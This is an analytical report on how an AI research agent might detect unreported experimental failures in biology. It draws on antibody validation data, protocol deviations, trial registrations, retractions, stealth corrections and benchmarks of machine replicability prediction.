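For example, a laboratory studies a protein in liver cells and detects it with an antibody, a molecule that should attach to that protein and nothing else. In 2016 the laboratory uses an antibody from supplier A. In 2018 it writes that it detected the protein "as previously described". In 2021 it uses an antibody from supplier B and gives no reason for the change.

The agent should first check that the two antibodies are really different, since companies sometimes resell each other's products. Many papers now give each antibody a Research Resource Identifier, a code that helps readers find the exact product. If the antibodies differ, the 2018 paper still doesn't show when the laboratory switched, which could have been at any time after the 2016 experiments.

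The agent may not need to guess whether the old antibody worked, because somebody may have tested it. YCharOS, an initiative launched in Montreal in 2020 (*Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research*), tests commercial antibodies on cells that make the target protein and on a version of the same cells that lacks the gene for it (knockout cells). A good antibody gives a signal only in the normal cells. If the signal also appears in the knockout cells, the antibody is detecting something else. *YCharOS open antibody characterisation data* explains that when cells can't survive without the gene, the testers reduce its activity instead.

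*Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance* (Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reported results for 614 antibodies against 65 human proteins. More than half failed in at least one tested application, and the failed antibodies had appeared in many published papers. Abcam, a supplier that works with YCharOS, cites the study for its statement that about 20% of protein studies use ineffective antibodies.

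A failed test doesn't show that every paper using the antibody is wrong, because the antibody may work in a different application and a paper may have supported its claim with other evidence. The tests also have limits. *A guide to selecting high-performing renewable antibodies for KIF5A (Q12840)*, a YCharOS report from June 2026, explains that the testers use standard conditions and don't repeat the experiments on independent biological samples. The programme also doesn't cover some widely used older antibodies.

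Ayoubi and colleagues report that suppliers reassessed more than half of the underperforming antibodies, and in many cases changed the recommended uses or withdrew the product. Suppliers have a commercial interest in the programme, since participating companies pay an annual fee and can use the results in their marketing, according to Only Good Antibodies, a group that campaigns for better testing. But withdrawing a product costs a company sales, so a withdrawal is fairly convincing evidence of a problem.

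If the laboratory switched suppliers because supplier A had stopped selling the antibody, it may never have noticed a fault. But supplier A may have withdrawn the antibody because it was faulty, so the agent should check why it was withdrawn before concluding that the switch had nothing to do with the antibody's quality.

### Clues to the reason for a change

The old antibody is more likely to have failed if the laboratory used the new one to repeat an experiment it had already published. Repeating finished work takes time and money, and a team has less reason to do it if it trusts the old result. In an invented example, 100 laboratories replace an antibody without explanation, and the old antibody had failed in 20 of them. Ten of those 20 repeat an earlier experiment, compared with eight of the other 80. A repeat therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the chance that the old antibody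 failed from 20% to 56%.

The result of the repeat shows whether the failure affected the published claim. If the new antibody gives the same result, the claim may be right even though the old antibody was poor. If the 2016 paper reported the protein in both liver and kidney cells and the 2021 paper mentions only liver, the laboratory may have found that the kidney signal was false. The omission is stronger evidence of a false signal if kidney cells were clearly relevant to the new paper.

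An added control can also suggest that the laboratory had doubts. A team that starts to include knockout cells may have learned that its old antibody gave a signal even when the target was absent. But knockout cells have also become easier to make, and a reviewer may have asked for them. Some journals publish their reviews, so an agent can sometimes check whether a reviewer did. If many laboratories in the field added the same control at about the same time, a change in standards is a better explanation than a failure in one of them.

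Who did the work and which other reagents changed can help distinguish a failure from routine turnover. A new student often brings different habits, so several unrelated details may change in the first paper with a new first author. A lab that switches to a cheaper supplier may replace several products at once. If the same people replaced only one antibody and kept everything else the same, a problem with that antibody is more plausible. They could still have replaced it because of price or delivery time, which papers rarely mention.

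### Protocols change without a failure

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative recorded how often laboratories depart from a protocol even when they have agreed to follow it. Its teams tried to repeat experiments from a broad sample of Brazilian biomedical papers, using three common methods. The coordinators copied each published method into a draft protocol and left gaps where the paper gave no detail. They told eLife in the interview *Reproducibility* that each laboratory filled the gaps independently, so the teams often had three different protocols for the same experiment. An agent that compared those protocols would find differences even though every team had started from the same paper.

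The teams registered their protocols before the experiments began, but departed from them in 95% of the 143 replications. Most departures happened because cells or animals behaved differently than expected, deliveries arrived late, equipment was unavailable, or COVID-19 closed the laboratory. A smaller share were mistakes or came from a preference for another way of doing the step. The teams didn't know the original results when they did the experiments, so they couldn't have changed a protocol to reproduce or avoid a particular result.

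A committee that also couldn't see the replication results decided which attempts were valid. It first accepted 97 of the 143, according to eLife, and the team later revised the number to 90. The 53 rejected attempts included 18 with serious departures from the protocol and nine with samples that were too small. The rejected replications succeeded about as often as the accepted ones, which suggests even large departures are a poor guide to the outcome. Effects had a weak tendency to shrink more when the committee judged that a team had departed further from its protocol, but the Initiative tested many such relationships, so this could be chance.

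These figures limit what the mere presence of a change can show. If 95% of successful approaches include some change, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.05, even if every failed approach includes one. The 95% comes from detailed laboratory records, and readers of published papers would see far fewer changes. An agent still needs to consider what changed, because almost every laboratory changes something.

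### Faults behind the wrong fly claims

The fruit-fly project described earlier gives some clues about which changes matter. Westlake and colleagues looked for the likely cause of error in 49 papers with challenged claims. Differences in the flies' genetic background were a common problem. Other claims relied on cells in a dish, which didn't behave like cells in a living fly, or on flies that made far too much of a protein. Early versions of RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, sometimes affected the wrong gene. Impure reagents also caused false results.

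Each of these faults could lead to a visible change in later papers. A laboratory worried about genetic background might breed its flies again with a standard strain or add a second, independent mutation. One worried about impurities might buy a purer reagent and repeat the experiment. But better tools also spread throughout the field, so many laboratories would have replaced early RNA interference even if their own results were sound. Westlake and colleagues' list also leaves out correct claims made using the same methods.

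Some of the proposed causes are guesses. A reviewer of *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity* objected that the paper had no experimental evidence for several of them, including impurities in one protein preparation. The reviewer preferred a case in which the testers had found the cause. An earlier paper had reported that flies with a fault in an enzyme that breaks down DNA had an overactive immune gene. The testers obtained the original flies and bred them to replace one chromosome, and the effect disappeared. The effect was also absent from flies with an independent mutation in the same enzyme.

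An agent that reads only papers can't do an experiment like that. If it sees that a laboratory has stopped using a fly strain, it can suggest genetic background as a possible reason, but the strain may also have died out or become contaminated. In another case the reviewer discusses, several fly stocks that should have carried a mutation turned out to have a normal copy of the gene. Nobody could tell whether the original study had used the wrong flies or another strain had mixed with them later, and the published protocol would look the same in both cases.

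### When the record shows the date

An agent could learn much more if laboratories recorded their changes the way clinical trial registries do. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated versions of each trial's entry, including its primary outcome, the main result the researchers plan to measure. A reader can compare the original plan with the published paper and see when the entry changed.

In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 147 properly registered trials. In 46 of them (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. They could judge the effect of the difference in 23 of these 46, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. This suggests that some researchers dropped outcomes with disappointing results. Comparing a trial with its registration also shows the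 reader which outcome to ask about, whereas an unexplained change of antibody may leave several earlier results in doubt.

Open records don't stop researchers from making undeclared changes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their original plans. They found that 58 trials had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter, and that the papers included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

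The date of a change can help show whether researchers were responding to bad results or making an ordinary change of plan. If they change the primary outcome before the first patient joins, they can't be reacting to the trial's results. A change after the last patient's final visit is more suspicious, although the researchers may not yet know who received which treatment. The registry shows when somebody updated the entry, but the decision may have come months earlier.

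Most bench research has no comparable history. Apart from the occasional published correction, readers usually have only the finished papers. Standvoss and colleagues found that 8% to 16% of papers, depending on the field, shared information about their methods in a repository. The most common repository was GitHub, which hosts code and keeps earlier versions. When a paper's code is there, an agent may be able to see when the laboratory changed its analysis, and sometimes a note explaining why, even if it can't tell when the laboratory changed an antibody.

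## What do retractions and corrections reveal about other failures?

Laboratories rarely publish their reasons for changing a protocol, but journals normally publish a notice when they correct or retract a paper, and some notices give the reason. An AI agent could treat these notices as records of particular failures. It could also use them as clues to problems in related papers, though this works much less well.

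In December 2025, *PLOS Pathogens* disclosed a previously unreported failure in a notice about a 2020 paper on how fruit flies switch on their immune genes. Cammarata-Mouchtouris, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, explain that the corresponding author contacted the journal because repeat experiments did not reproduce one supplementary figure. That figure had seemed to show that some genes became active within an hour of an immune challenge and others only after three hours. Nobody knows why the repeats failed, and the notice withdraws the passage that relied on the figure.

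The author also tried to check the rest of the paper but could not repeat another experiment because its plasmids (small rings of DNA) had been lost. An agent should record that experiment as unchecked, since the loss is not evidence for or against the result.

Until the notice appeared, probably only the laboratory and the people it had told knew about the failed repeats. An outsider could have learned little from citations, because few people cite a paper for one supplementary figure.

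The journal considered the paper's overall conclusions unaffected. Retraction Watch's *A call to end the impact on conclusions test for retraction* (2026), a guest post by a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, criticises this kind of reasoning because it lets authors correct any amount of data or methods as long as they maintain that their conclusions stand. In the fly case, the journal made an editorial judgement and reported no new test of the main claim. The claim may well be right, but it has slightly less support than in 2020.

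### Error, fraud and paper mills

A retraction for honest error is the most likely to involve an experiment that didn't work. The team may have used contaminated materials, for example, or made a mistake in its code. A retraction for fraud is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have invented data after the real experiment failed or may never have done the experiment. Paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers and sell places in the author list, typically fabricate their results, so retractions of their papers reveal almost nothing about real experiments.

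Honest errors account for a minority of retractions. They made up 14.9% of 381 cases in *Retractions in Rheumatology* (2026) and 21.5% of 181 cases in *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* (2025). The share was 6.1% in *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* (2025), but that study includes many papers that the publisher Hindawi retracted in 2023 because of compromised peer review. Without them, the share of nursing retractions due to misconduct drops from 87.3% to 66.9%.

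Paper mills also explain much of the recent growth in retractions. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counts 246 paper-mill retractions in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023, when they made up about half of all retractions. An agent would be badly wrong to treat this growth as a sign that more experiments were failing.

Retractions are hard to sort by type because many notices are vague. *Retractions of publications in radiomics* (2025), which covers research that extracts data from medical images, found that 11 of 20 notices used standard text that did not distinguish misconduct from honest error.

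When a notice gives details, an agent should record whether the findings still stand separately from whether anyone behaved badly. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) sorted 1,104 biomedical retractions by whether the findings were still valid. Some were, for example when the publisher had printed the same article twice. Others were uncertain, often because nobody could replicate them, or clearly invalid because of fraud or a fatal mistake. Fraud and honest mistakes can both invalidate a finding, but only honest mistakes show how a real experiment went wrong.

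### Most failures never lead to a retraction

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that about one in 10,000 papers is retracted. At that rate, we would expect 0.04 retractions among the 400 fruit-fly papers in the ReproSci project, but at least 49 of them contained a claim that later work contradicted. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of all papers had a seriously wrong main claim and that every retracted paper was one of them. Journals would still retract only one wrong paper in 1,000, so the absence of a retraction is almost no evidence that a paper is right.

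Whether a paper is retracted also depends on how many people examine it. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) studied biomedical retractions from 1972 to 2006 and found that they were most frequent among highly cited articles. An error in an obscure paper may be just as serious, but fewer people are likely to notice it. An agent that learned to recognize failed experiments from retractions would therefore be learning partly to recognize closely watched papers.

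### Does citing a retracted paper predict retraction?

If a retraction casts doubt on related papers, an agent could learn more from this small set of known cases. The Feet of Clay Detector already flags papers that cite retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi describes an earlier analysis by Lou and colleagues, which found that 1.43% of 775,000 articles citing retracted papers had themselves been retracted, 12 times the global rate. But journals often retract papers in batches, and papers in the same journal tend to cite one another, so a few journals retracting many bad papers at once could produce this association.

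Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether the association could predict future retractions. The test used 10.5 million biomedical papers published between 2015 and 2023 that no journal had retracted by the end of January 2024. A program counted each paper's references to work retracted by that date. Mohasel Arjomandi froze these counts and compared them with retractions between February 2024 and October 2026. Journals retracted 4,323 of the papers in that period, or 0.041%.

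| Retracted papers in the reference list | Papers | Later retractions | Share retracted | Share retracted, without reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,277,289 | 3,640 | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 187,735 | 502 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 23,200 | 119 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3 or 4 | 6,175 | 51 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 1,451 | 11 | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Papers that cited at least one retracted paper were 8.8 times as likely to be retracted later. Much of this difference came from journals, but among papers from the same journal and year, the odds ratio was still 2.99 (95% interval 2.73 to 3.27). It hardly changed when the analysis also compared papers with reference lists of similar length, so the association isn't just due to long lists being more likely to include a retracted paper. Being cited by a retracted paper was at least as informative, with an odds ratio of 3.76.

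Even so, the association is of little use for finding the papers that journals will retract. Of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, journals later retracted only nine (0.9%) during the study, although that is 22 times the base rate. Counting retracted references would also miss most cases, because 84% of the papers that were later retracted cited no retracted work.

The precision is low mainly because retractions are rare. Citing at least one retracted paper has a likelihood ratio of about 7.6, higher than that of most signs considered so far. If 30% of papers were later retracted, matching the failure rate in the earlier invented example, this sign would raise a paper's chance of retraction to 77%. With the real base rate of 0.041%, it raises the chance to 0.31%, or about one in 320.

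Reviews made the ranking worse because they cite many papers, including retracted ones, but are almost never retracted themselves. Without reviews, 22 of the top 1,000 papers were later retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi added this analysis after seeing the outcomes, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones, though the reason for excluding reviews is sensible.

The best predictor also changed within a few months. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date back to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, journals later retracted 6.8% of the 1,000 papers ranked highest by the journal's past retraction rate, compared with 1.1% of those ranked highest by reference count. From January 2024, after the wave had passed, journals retracted only one of the top 1,000 papers ranked by the journal's rate. An agent tuned on the earlier period would have learned to rely on a predictor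 that failed a few months later.

These results measure how well the links predict retraction, which is a stand-in for failure. Some of the 991 papers may be wrong but not retracted, and others may be retracted later, since the study followed them for less than three years. The share with serious problems could therefore be well above 0.9%. But the study doesn't show how many of the retractions involved failed experiments. Paper mills accounted for 418 of the 4,323, and the analysis did not divide the rest into fraud and honest error.

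### A retracted claim that may have been right

How much a retraction matters to a citing paper depends on how that paper used the retracted work. Van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, examined this for a December 2012 *Nature* paper, which claimed that blocking the protein sirtuin-2 prevents a type of cell death called programmed necrosis, or necroptosis.

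Other laboratories could not reproduce the result. Newton, Hildebrand and colleagues (2014), in *Is SIRT2 required for necroptosis?*, tried the drug that blocks sirtuin-2 from four sources, and three independent molecules that reduce the activity of its gene. *Nature* published a retraction in February 2014.

By March 2015, 57 papers had cited the retracted one directly, including 26 original studies. Those studies mostly cited it in their introductions or discussions, with only three citations in results sections and one in a methods section. Most of the 26 would therefore lose some background or supporting evidence if the claim were false, but their own experiments could still be sound. Van der Vet and Nijveen also looked for the claim in papers connected to the retracted paper only through a chain of citations, and did not find it.

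It isn't clear that the claim was false. Van der Vet and Nijveen mention two 2016 papers, by researchers who had no part in either the original study or the work that prompted its retraction, which suggest that the original result was right. This support is weaker than it sounds because the two papers share two authors, Preyat and Leo, and because the title of the experimental one refers to sirtuins in general, a family of several proteins.

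Later reviews don't settle the question either. *The Role of Necroptosis* (2021) and *SIRT2 plays complex roles in neuroinflammation neuroimmunology-associated disorders* (2023) both say sirtuin-2 is involved in this type of cell death. The 2021 review cites a more recently identified group of proteins in support, but restating the claim in a review doesn't test it again. An agent should record the claim as disputed. The retraction is good evidence that several laboratories couldn't make the experiment work, but weaker evidence that sirtuin-2 has no role.

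### Damage to neighbouring research

A retraction can also cause a decline in research that had nothing wrong with it. Azoulay and colleagues compared 60,000 articles on subjects close to those of retracted papers with 110,000 control articles from the same journals and periods. After the retraction, the related articles received about 6% fewer citations than expected. Citations did not fall broadly when the retraction was due to plagiarism or a publisher's mistake, which suggests that scientists were responding to doubts about the science.

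But scientists also seem to have been responding to the scandal. Even among retractions that left the findings completely invalid, neighbouring articles lost more citations after fraud than after honest error. Scientists in industry, who probably worry less about academic reputation, reacted much less than those in universities. Azoulay and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that some researchers avoid a field because they don't want to be associated with it.

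New publications and NIH funding also fell in the affected fields, so a retraction is another possible reason for a research line to stop. For example, *Science* published a South Korean stem-cell paper in 2005 and retracted it within a year amid findings of fraud. Some researchers left the field, and others did not explore some of the paper's proposed methods for several years. In 2007 a Harvard group showed that some of the paper's lesser claims were useful.

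A 6% fall is also too small to detect in most individual papers. By the formula given earlier, a paper would need about 1,100 expected citations for an agent to distinguish the fall from chance.

*Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect on papers that cite retracted work. The typical paper received 10.7% fewer citations than expected in the second year and 40.1% fewer by the tenth. These figures are hard to interpret because a few highly cited papers can pull a journal's average above the citation counts of most of its papers. If the expected counts were averages, many ordinary papers would show a shortfall too. The study also measured only lost citations and did not check whether the citing papers were wrong.

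Shared authorship is a more direct link, at least for misconduct. The limbic's *Top-cited scientists linked to quarter of retracted RCTs* (2026) reports that six researchers accounted for 22% of retracted randomised trials. The study suggests that other articles by such researchers may deserve scrutiny, but notes that retractions are not a random sample of bad papers. After one retraction, investigators are likely to check the same author's other work, which adds to the apparent clustering. A record of fabrication is a good reason to distrust an author's data, but it gives little help in finding honest experiments that failed.

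### Citations after a retraction

Furman and colleagues also measured how much retraction reduces a paper's own citations by comparing 677 retracted biomedical articles with the articles published just before and after them in the same journals. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), citations fell by 65% overall after retraction, with a drop of 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

Mohasel Arjomandi's figures for 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 are very similar once put on the same scale. Before retraction, these papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as matched controls. The ratio was 0.66 a year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that. Relative to their level before retraction, citations had therefore fallen by about 49% after one year and 64% after two.

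The higher starting level helps explain why some studies find no decline. Neale and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between retracted papers and controls after retraction. In a comment at The Scholarly Kitchen, Furman explained that retracted papers start out with more citations, so they can lose a large share and still have about as many as the controls.

A 2026 study by Studd and colleagues also found that retractions and other notices had little effect on citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes their analysis of 172 clinical-trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of these, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached other notices to 41. Citations to these 102 papers rose and fell in much the same way as citations to the 70 without notices.

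Timing probably explains part of this. The notices appeared on average five years after publication, while citations peaked after 45 to 65 months. Many of the notices therefore arrived when citations were about to fall anyway. By contrast, half of the retractions in Furman and colleagues' sample came within two years. Most of the notices in the 2026 study were also milder than a retraction, and Studd and colleagues say that many appeared only on the journal's website and never reached the indexing services.

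The comparison group may have hidden an effect as well. All 172 papers had the same author, so readers who heard about the allegations could have stopped citing the unflagged papers too. Studd and colleagues believe their result applies more widely because the papers came from 65 journals, but Jodi Schneider, who studies retracted research at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, is less convinced. The larger studies are better evidence of the average retraction's effect, while the 2026 study suggests that a late or poorly publicised notice may have very little effect. Steady citations after such a notice are therefore weak evidence that the finding held up.

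The size of the fall also depends on how well known the paper is. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers to controls and found that highly cited papers lost more citations. These papers also tended to lose a larger share of their citations, although some differences between groups were not significant. Memon and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which people pass on news of a retraction mainly to those who already know the original claim. By the same reasoning, news of a silent failure would spread most widely for famous techniques and might never reach the few people using an obscure one.

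Later papers rarely mention that work they cite has been retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi cites an analysis of biomedical articles which found that only 5.4% of citations made after a retraction mentioned it. An agent therefore has to check whether each paper has been retracted, especially since language models can also rely on retracted work.

### Changes made without notice

Looking up a paper's status won't reveal changes the journal made without announcing them. Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, define a stealth correction as at least one change to a published article without a correction note or any other sign of the change. They documented 131 affected articles published between 2005 and 2024.

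Physics World reports that Aquarius raised a problem with a figure and found a month later that the journal had updated it without a correction notice. Of the 131 stealth corrections, 92 involved figures, data or text, the parts of a paper most likely to matter to someone looking for a failed experiment. Replacing a figure may only fix a mistake in assembling the images, but it may also remove the evidence that led a reader to doubt the experiment.

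Nobody knows how common stealth corrections are. Aquarius and colleagues collected cases that they or other volunteers had already noticed, many of them on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. A collection made this way can't be used to estimate frequency. It does show that stealth corrections happen in several fields and at several publishers, although Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024) reports that 76 of the 131 came from a single journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*.

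Finding more unannounced changes to published papers requires copies of the same paper from different dates. An agent could save each paper on first reading and later compare that copy with the journal's current version, or look for older copies in archives and repositories. It could use PubPeer comments to choose which figures to compare first. Earlier copies of older papers may no longer exist. Aquarius and colleagues recommend that publishers log every change publicly so that readers don't have to rely on saved copies.

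## How well can machines predict which results will hold?

All the signs considered so far appear after an experiment is over. An AI agent could also estimate how likely claims are to be right and look for silent failures around the doubtful ones. Researchers have tested machines on two related tasks: predicting whether a published claim will survive a new test, and predicting the result of a laboratory experiment before seeing it. Neither task detects silent failures, because predicting that an experiment would fail doesn't show that anyone tried it.

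### Drug claims and robot experiments

An early attempt in biology was *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019). It checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene against LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of substances and recorded the changes in gene activity. A claim counted as replicated if the LINCS data showed a change in the same direction. There are only two directions, so about half of the claims would match by chance.

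Overall, 55.6% of the claims matched, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. For many pairs of drugs and genes, the robots' results varied with the cell type, dose or timing, so Danchev and colleagues concentrated on the 41% with a consistent effect. Among these, claims that generally had only one supporting paper matched 60.1% of the time, 19% more often than expected. Claims with the strongest support, which averaged about seven confirming papers, matched roughly 73% of the time, 45.5% more often than expected.

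Claims that appeared in only one paper failed to match the robots' data 39.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the first papers of claims that later gained strong support. This is some evidence that claims without follow-up are less likely to hold. Danchev and colleagues suggest that many of the single-paper claims were chance findings, and that scientists who tested them again would have been more likely to leave the results unpublished. The point about unpublished results is an inference, because the data can't show whether anyone ran those tests. The comparison is also biased in favor of the supported claims, because later papers had already agreed with them.

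A lack of follow-up was also so common in this literature that it was weak evidence about any one claim. Of the drug claims, 89% had only one supporting paper, whereas 28% of the fruit-fly claims were unchallenged. Suppose half of the drug claims were wrong and none of the wrong ones had a second supporting paper. Even then, 78% of the correct claims would also lack a second paper, so wrong claims would be only 1.3 times as likely as correct ones to lack one (a likelihood ratio of 1.3).

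Danchev and colleagues also examined who wrote the papers behind the 2,493 claims that had several papers and a consistent effect. Claims replicated more often when the papers came from separate teams that used different methods. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims with the most independent authors as for those with the least independent, and the ratio for independent methods was about the same. Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs that didn't. An agent should therefore give less weight to several confirmations from one circle of co-authors than to the same number from separate teams. It can't make this comparison for a claim with a single paper, where an unreported failure would be hardest to see.

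In *Prediction of robust scientific facts from literature* (2022), Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans predicted which claims about how genes regulate one another were robust. They combined published findings and gave more weight to those with features associated with replication.

### Machines that learned from experts

More recent tests cover the social and behavioural sciences, where researchers have replicated many more studies. The SCORE programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded, combined replications with attempts to predict their outcomes. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 (55%).

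The percentage of replications that succeed depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 ways of judging a replication and found success rates from 29% to 75%. A forecast can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another for the same data.

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems for the same programme. Their methods included simulated prediction markets, statistical models with interpretable features, and analysis of the structure of a paper's argument. The systems reproduced the spread of human experts' judgements moderately well, but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that didn't.

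This is partly because Rajtmajer and colleagues, who had only a limited set of replication outcomes, designed the systems to predict what experts would think of a claim. A machine that learns to imitate experts will also learn their mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about what a machine could do if it learned from outcomes. Someone building a detector for silent failures would be tempted to take the same shortcut, since experts' suspicions are much easier to collect than confirmed failures. In the fruit-fly project, every suspicion that the experts tested was correct, but they had missed many other wrong claims.

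### Three rounds of forecasts

The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, opened a public competition in 2025 called the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. Teams scored each claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. They received the text of the claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models and agents, and train it on hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects. The outcomes they had to predict were not yet public.

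The organisers ranked the teams by Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a team could score 0.25 without reading any claims. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.33 on average.

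| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth and the bottom-rated fifth | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |

In the first round, every team did better than random numbers and worse than a constant 0.5. The score has three parts that help explain what changed afterwards:

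Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty, r × (1 − r), measures how hard the outcomes are to predict for someone who knows only the overall replication rate, r. It is highest when half of the claims replicate. It was between 0.247 and 0.249 in all three rounds, so the Center for Open Science could rule out differences in difficulty as the main reason for the changes.

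Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't. The first round's forecasts had almost no resolution, because about half of the claims replicated whether or not the teams had rated them highly. In the second round, the top-rated claims replicated more than twice as often as the bottom-rated ones.

Even that much separation improves the score only slightly. Suppose a team in the second round had sorted the claims into a top fifth, a bottom fifth and a middle group, and had forecast each group's true replication rate. Its resolution would have been about 0.020 and its Brier score about 0.227. With the third round's rates, they would have been 0.010 and 0.238. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research. A team could reach 0.20 by sorting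 the claims into two halves with replication rates of 72% and 28%, and forecasting those rates.

Calibration error measures the gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the claims replicated. If a team gives 100 claims a 70% chance each, about 70 should replicate. In the third round, claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than the teams expected. The organisers think the teams may have relied too much on the earlier rounds, when the replication rate was higher. Setting every forecast ten percentage points too high would add 0.01 to the score of otherwise accurate forecasts, cancelling the improvement from the third round's resolution.

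The third round may also have been weaker because its claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, or because there were only 41 of them. It is unclear whether the second round went so well because the teams could train on the first round's outcomes, which came from the same programme as the new claims, or because seven of the 15 teams were new. An agent that looks for silent failures in biology would probably resemble the teams in the first or third round, since it would have few or no past outcomes of exactly the right kind.

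A low rating is roughly as informative as the missing follow-up in the earlier invented example. In the third round, 71% of the claims rated in the lowest fifth failed to replicate, compared with 54% of all claims, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Flagging that fifth would have caught only about a quarter of the failures. In the second round the ratio was about 2.5. These figures somewhat overstate how well the forecasts work, because they come from each team's best set, which the organisers could identify only after they knew the outcomes.

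The task was also easier than finding rare failures because about half of the claims failed. Flagging a claim was therefore often correct even when the forecast added little information.

All of these claims are social or behavioural. A p-value close to the usual threshold is a reasonable warning about a psychology experiment with too few participants. But a biology experiment in which an antibody attached to the wrong protein, or a fly strain carried a second mutation, could produce a very small p-value every time.

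### Predicting laboratory results

Two benchmarks from 2026 are closer to biology because they test whether a machine can predict laboratory results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in papers published after March 2025. Half are about biology, and a quarter each are about physics and chemistry. A model received a description of the experiment and the measurements, and had to choose an answer, describe the result or give a number. In one biology question, it had to predict in which of two monkey species the animals would be more tolerant of one another and better at solving puzzles.

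Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models without web search, so that the models couldn't look up the papers. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 25.3% of the questions correctly, while human experts answered 20.3% correctly. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and each answered questions close to their specialty.

Gemini 3 Pro gave about 20 more correct answers than the experts, and about 18 of those were on chemistry questions, where the experts got only 9 of 102 right. In biology, the experts scored 23.2% and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 25.1%, a difference of about four questions out of 203 that could easily be chance.

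The scores also include some successful guessing. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the benchmark and had three or four options, so guessing would get between a quarter and a third of them right. Gemini 3 Pro got 36% of them right, and 13% of the questions that needed a number. A silent failure doesn't come with a list of possible explanations, so the scores on open questions are a better guide to how a model would do on its own.

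The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Both groups rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. They did better on questions the experts had rated as feasible, so some of their answers were more reliable than others, but their own ratings couldn't be used to tell which.

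The models' accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average when experts supplied relevant facts from earlier research, but usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes first. An agent that searches for silent failures would have to decide for itself which earlier work matters, and Sehwag and colleagues found these models poor at that. The models they tested are now several generations old, so newer ones with web access may do better.

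### Agents with tools and eight hours

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models far more help in *Science Prediction Universe*. Each model worked as an agent for up to eight hours, with web search, scientific software and a graphics processor. It had to rank a set of similar experiments, such as the same reaction with different additives, by a measured result. It was not allowed to look up the original study or use results from the same type of experiment.

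The score was the Spearman correlation between the agent's ranking and the measured one. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and random rankings average 0. The 100 public tasks came from recent papers in *Nature* and related journals, and the 16 private tasks came from unpublished experiments.

On the public tasks, 13 combinations of model and settings had average scores from 0.227 to 0.478. The typical run ordered 64% of pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best agents did better than chance on only about half the tasks, partly because some tasks had so few experiments that a random order could score highly.

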